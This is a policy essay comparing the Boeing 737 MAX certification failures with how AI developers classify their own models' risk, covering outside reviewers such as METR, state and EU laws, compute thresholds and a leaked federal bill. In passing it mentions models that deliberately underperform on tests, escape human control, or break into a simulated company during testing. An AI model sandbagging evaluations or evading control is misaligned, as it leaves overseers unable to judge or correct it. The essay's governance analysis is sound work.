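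The class determined how much Boeing had to do about the failure. The usual standards allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight-hours and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion, and they require that no single fault be able to cause a catastrophic failure. A catastrophic rating would therefore have ruled out MCAS's reliance on one sensor at a time, although the plane carried two. The class also affects what training pilots need, and Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator sessions for the MAX.

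Boeing justified the rating by assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took 10 seconds, with "catastrophic" consequences, and Boeing did not tell the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's fact sheet on a reform bill (2020). The tests behind the rating were also easier than a real failure, because Boeing moved the tail as MCAS would have but did not simulate a faulty sensor. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings.

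The assumption about pilots had some basis. On the flight before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same fault on the same plane, switched off the automatic control of the tail and landed safely. But the rating was right only if practically every crew would do the same.

Boeing also changed MCAS after first assessing it. Boeing had designed the software for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but in March 2016 extended it to low speeds, where it could tilt the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and Boeing kept the "major" rating. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, later found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessment as MCAS changed, or adequately reviewed the assumptions behind the design.

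The MAX was also classified as a changed version of a plane first certified in 1967, so Boeing had to reassess only the parts it had changed and the parts those changes affected. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but not for their cumulative effect. An AI developer can likewise miss a danger that builds up over several models if it compares each model only with the previous one.

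### What the FAA missed, and what Congress changed

Most aviation authorities delegate work to manufacturers because they need the expertise of the manufacturers' employees, and the panel did not object to this in itself. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. Some engineers in the FAA office that supervised Boeing had limited experience with important parts of the design, and the panel heard that Boeing employees acting for the FAA faced undue pressure.

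FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. They began asking Boeing detailed questions about it in January 2019, after airlines had flown the MAX for almost 20 months. The FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of MCAS either, partly because the draft of the pilots' manual no longer described it.

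Yet Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, according to *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, treats two crashes of a "compliant airplane" as evidence that the regulatory system itself was broken.

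Congress changed the law in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, and the FAA has to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. Supervisors who interfere with those employees face penalties. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical new features. This last requirement directly addresses the mistake behind the MCAS rating.

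After the reforms, the FAA still delegated work to Boeing and depended on the company. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, but the auditors still doubted that the FAA could spot the next serious problem among the decisions it left to Boeing.

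Boeing had less power over definitions than an AI developer has. Regulators had written the four classes of failure and the requirements for each. Boeing only decided which class a failure belonged in and supplied the evidence, but that was enough to produce a disastrous mistake. An AI developer also writes the classes, and no American agency has to certify its model before release.

### Who reviews Anthropic's determinations?

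AI companies have begun to invite outside reviewers. Anthropic has described in the most detail how such review should work, though it calls the practice an experiment. Four questions matter for any outside review: who chooses the reviewer, what the reviewer can see, who can remove material from the published version, and what happens if the reviewer disagrees with the company.

Anthropic chooses its own outside reviewers, though for a formal review under its policy it must consult its board and get the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people working on the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not be close to anyone who works there. Anthropic also says reviewers should not be teams whose income, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

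METR, the non-profit that has done most of these reviews, is funded by donations. It took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn 2026 assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That removes the clearest problem with issuer-paid credit ratings. But METR still depends on companies for access, and it would have little to evaluate if no leading developer let it in. METR reports that it has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which gives it some protection because no single company could end its work.

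Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) named two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture has far more staff than METR, but it also has more reason to keep Anthropic happy, because it announced a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

METR's access to information and its freedom to publish changed considerably within a few months. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

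For its autumn assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company, who interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and removed a great deal, but METR was allowed to disclose that information had been removed and say whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

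Six METR staff now have nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, along with company computers and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). These terms are much better than those Jurkovic and her colleagues worked under, although Anthropic granted the access voluntarily.

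Outside reviewers' access to private reports has already proved useful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that its research had not yet doubled in speed, but added in the private version of the Risk Report that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Readers learned of this doubt only because METR had read both versions.

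### What happens when the reviewer disagrees?

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and no clause obliges them to follow an outside reviewer or even to reply. The formal review also starts late. The two executives normally approve the report before Anthropic sends it to the board and the trust, and reviewers receive it within a week of that sending. They then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

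Anthropic must arrange an outside review only for reports covering a model that it judges to have crossed the automated-research threshold. The rule is partly circular, because a conclusion that a model has not crossed does not itself have to be reviewed. Anthropic had concluded that the models of July 2026 had not crossed, so the policy did not require a review. METR reviewed that conclusion at Anthropic's invitation and thought it plausible that the models had crossed.

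The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand a review of any Risk Report. It cannot overturn a determination and seldom has to approve one, but it elects most of the board. If the trust repeatedly failed to persuade the executives, it could eventually elect directors who would replace them. This gives it strong leverage in a long dispute but would do little to stop a release planned for next week.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it has followed its main procedures. The check does not cover whether its decisions were right. The 737 MAX might well have passed such a check, since Boeing and the FAA had followed their procedures.

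Non-binding reviews can still change what a company publishes. When METR (2026) criticised the February report, Anthropic drafted corrections, and METR published one review of the original text and another of the expected revision. The policy also allows formal reviewers to publish anything about Anthropic's conduct that doesn't reveal confidential information. A company preparing to sell shares would want to avoid a public statement from its own reviewer that a model was in the wrong class.

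The UK's AI Security Institute is independent in a different way because it is part of the government. It doesn't need income from the companies it tests, and it can hire specialists a small charity could not afford. Its test of OpenAI's Astra was the best outside evidence for that model's rating. But developers give it access by agreement, and it is not a regulator, so it can report that a model breaks into a simulated company but can't classify the model or stop its release.

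### What do the laws leave to the developer?

Legislators have required companies to have a safety framework but have mostly let them set the thresholds. The table covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice.

| | What the rules fix | What the developer defines | If it breaks its own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Which developers it covers, what counts as catastrophic risk, and deadlines for reporting serious incidents | Its thresholds, its tests and the safeguards that follow | The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation |
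| RAISE Act (due to apply from January 2027) | Much the same, with a new state office to oversee developers | Much the same | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and code | Which models it covers, four risks that every signatory must assess, and the need for measurable tiers | Where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable, with reasons | Under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

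California law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to an incident causing more than 50 casualties or more than a billion dollars in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The developer still decides how to tell whether a model has abilities that could lead to such an incident. It may use several tiers of threshold and word them as loosely as it likes.

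A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore legally rewrite a threshold that is about to become burdensome. But SB 53 does make it harder for a company to quietly ignore a promise. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

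New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill in June 2025 that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have found a model too dangerous to release even if its developer's policy allowed it. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

The European rules give companies less discretion. Companies that sign the code must justify where they put their tiers. They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but the Act applies to everyone who sells such a model in Europe. The European Commission can demand stronger safeguards or order a company to withdraw a model, so a European official could in principle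 overrule a developer's determination.

European fines can also be much larger. The strictest duties in SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of their revenue for a year. A company with €10 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of €300 million, or 3%.

### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

In a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic gives "catastrophic risk" its "plain meaning" rather than California's definition, with examples such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It deals with the legal definitions in separate compliance documents.

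Suppose someone uses a model's expert advice to release a toxin that kills 60 people. The death toll exceeds California's limit, but few people would say the attack destabilised global systems. The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons covers only those with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that helped with nothing worse than this toxin could fall below Anthropic's threshold and still pose a catastrophic risk under Californian law.

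Anthropic keeps the two apart because its policy is meant for the worst dangers, and if it adopted each legislature's definition, it would have to revise its thresholds whenever one of them changed a number. But this means the document people argue about may not be the one the Attorney General enforces. OpenAI similarly separates its Preparedness Framework from its *Frontier Governance Framework*. California's rule against misleading statements still applies to both kinds of document, so a company can't safely tell the public one thing and the state another.

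Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) foresaw part of this problem in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, an essay about the first version of Anthropic's policy. Kasirzadeh argued that choosing how many deaths count as a catastrophe involves power over how people value human life. A company could argue for a higher number simply to get its model into a lower class. The legislators of California and New York at least had to choose their number in public, and voters can remove them from office.

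### Counting operations instead of dangers

The laws also contain a classification that developers have little power over. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶, ten times as high.

A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about

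6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

It would fall under the European rules for the most powerful models but not under SB 53.

The number of operations in a training run is much easier to check than whether a model gives "significant help" to a novice. A developer knows roughly what the number will be before the run starts, and an inspector can compare it with the number of chips and how long they ran. The number stays the same even if the model deliberately underperforms on tests or the company chooses easier ones.

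But the number of operations is a poor measure of danger. Anthropic once estimated that better algorithms made training 2.8 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could build a model as capable as the one in the example about 16 months later with a quarter of the computing power, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both lines.

Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, or let a model think for longer when it answers. Either can make a model more capable than one would expect from the number of operations used to train it. A specialised biology model might be more useful to a weapon maker than a chatbot trained with a hundred times as many operations. Conversely, a developer could use 10²⁶ operations to train a model that forecasts the weather.

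European legislators allowed for some of these errors. A company can argue that its model is harmless despite being over the line, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the line or move the line. California requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes.

A count of operations is therefore better for deciding which developers to inspect than for deciding what safeguards a model needs. Unlike a capability threshold, it brings a developer under the rules before the developer has judged its own model, so a developer that has found no dangerous abilities still has to show how it looked for them. But small developers will eventually be able to build models that are dangerous by today's standards with too few operations to be covered.

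### An accord and a leaked bill

The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a commitment to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

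The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before anyone has settled the standards. This order could make sense, since auditors need time to learn how a company works and could help write sensible standards. But until those standards exist, an auditor can check only whether a company does what it says it does. And standards for internal controls might not specify where any capability threshold should lie.

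Anthropic wants Congress to require outside evaluation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to slow the most advanced development. Amodei published it in November, a month after Politico obtained a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress.

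*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the leaked draft would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic admitted that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

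In aviation, the manufacturer must show that a plane complies before it can carry passengers. The draft would have required the government to prove the danger, using evidence held mostly by the company. The government would also have had to prove that the danger was imminent, which is difficult when the danger is a weapon that somebody might build with a model's help a year later.

The leaked draft bill also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's own policy, which says the company's recommendations would work best if outside bodies decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough. The bill would have given outsiders the final decision only in an emergency. Anthropic could reply that a modest bill has a better chance of passing than an ambitious one, and that a court order is still more than the federal government can rely on now.

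### Do binding promises reward vague ones?

If the law makes a company keep its promises, the easiest way to comply is to promise little. A developer can be caught breaking a commitment to act when a model doubles a novice's chance of making a weapon, but almost never a commitment to act when a model gives "significant" help. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI's defence rested on an ambiguity in its own table.

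Anterola and colleagues describe how vagueness can spread. If outsiders can't compare or audit thresholds, a developer with weak ones can claim to be as careful as its competitors while releasing models faster, which puts pressure on the others to loosen theirs. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law played a part, but any company's lawyers would now think hard before approving such a definite promise.

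Even so, a binding promise is better than one a company can ignore, and some developers had promised very little before. Of the twelve policies METR compared in 2025, three had no capability thresholds and four set no conditions for halting development. SB 53 requires any large developer it covers to describe its thresholds. It also makes changes visible, so critics can challenge them even when nobody has broken the law.

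Putting some of the definition into the rules themselves would stop developers from benefiting from vagueness. The European requirement for measurable tiers does this in part. A legislature could also set a minimum threshold, as Anterola and colleagues propose for cyberattacks. This minimum would work somewhat like the floor under banks' own risk models.

Kasirzadeh suggests that developers should owe more money the less accurately they classified their models. This remedy doesn't depend on wording, and it would give developers a reason to look hard for dangers they might have missed. It could work for cyberattacks, where mistakes show quickly, but would work badly for pandemics, because no company could pay for the damage.

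### Could a public body do any better?

FAA engineers didn't understand MCAS, even though the agency had decades of experience and legal power over Boeing. An AI regulator would start with neither, and it would be trying to hire people whom AI companies pay very well. It might set thresholds that were precise and compulsory but wrong. Those thresholds could stay in law for years, whereas a mistake in a company's policy affects only that company, which can correct it in weeks.

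In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks much of the talk about auditing the risk of people losing control of AI is premature, because companies' claims about this risk are too imprecise to verify and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. An auditor who certified such claims would give them undeserved authority.

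Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can check their reasoning. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and anyone could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Anthropic's redactions show how difficult it will be to publish this much.

This is a good argument against giving a regulator the power to write detailed thresholds for loss of control in 2026. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where the AI Security Institute has shown that a public body can build tests harder than most models can pass. Governments may also have an advantage in judging biological and nuclear threats, because they have classified information about weapons and the people who want them.

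A regulator could also be useful before it knew where the lines should go. It could require a company to state its baseline and the uplift it considers significant, and to apply the stricter class while the classification is in doubt. It could give outside reviewers a legal right of access, so that a critical report would not put their future access at risk. It could insist on checking the company's most important assumptions itself, as Congress required after the 737 MAX crashes. Officials would not need to know more about a model than the people who built it, but there would have to be enough of them to read what the company sends. The panel that examined the 737 MAX suspected that the FAA had too few specialists even for that.
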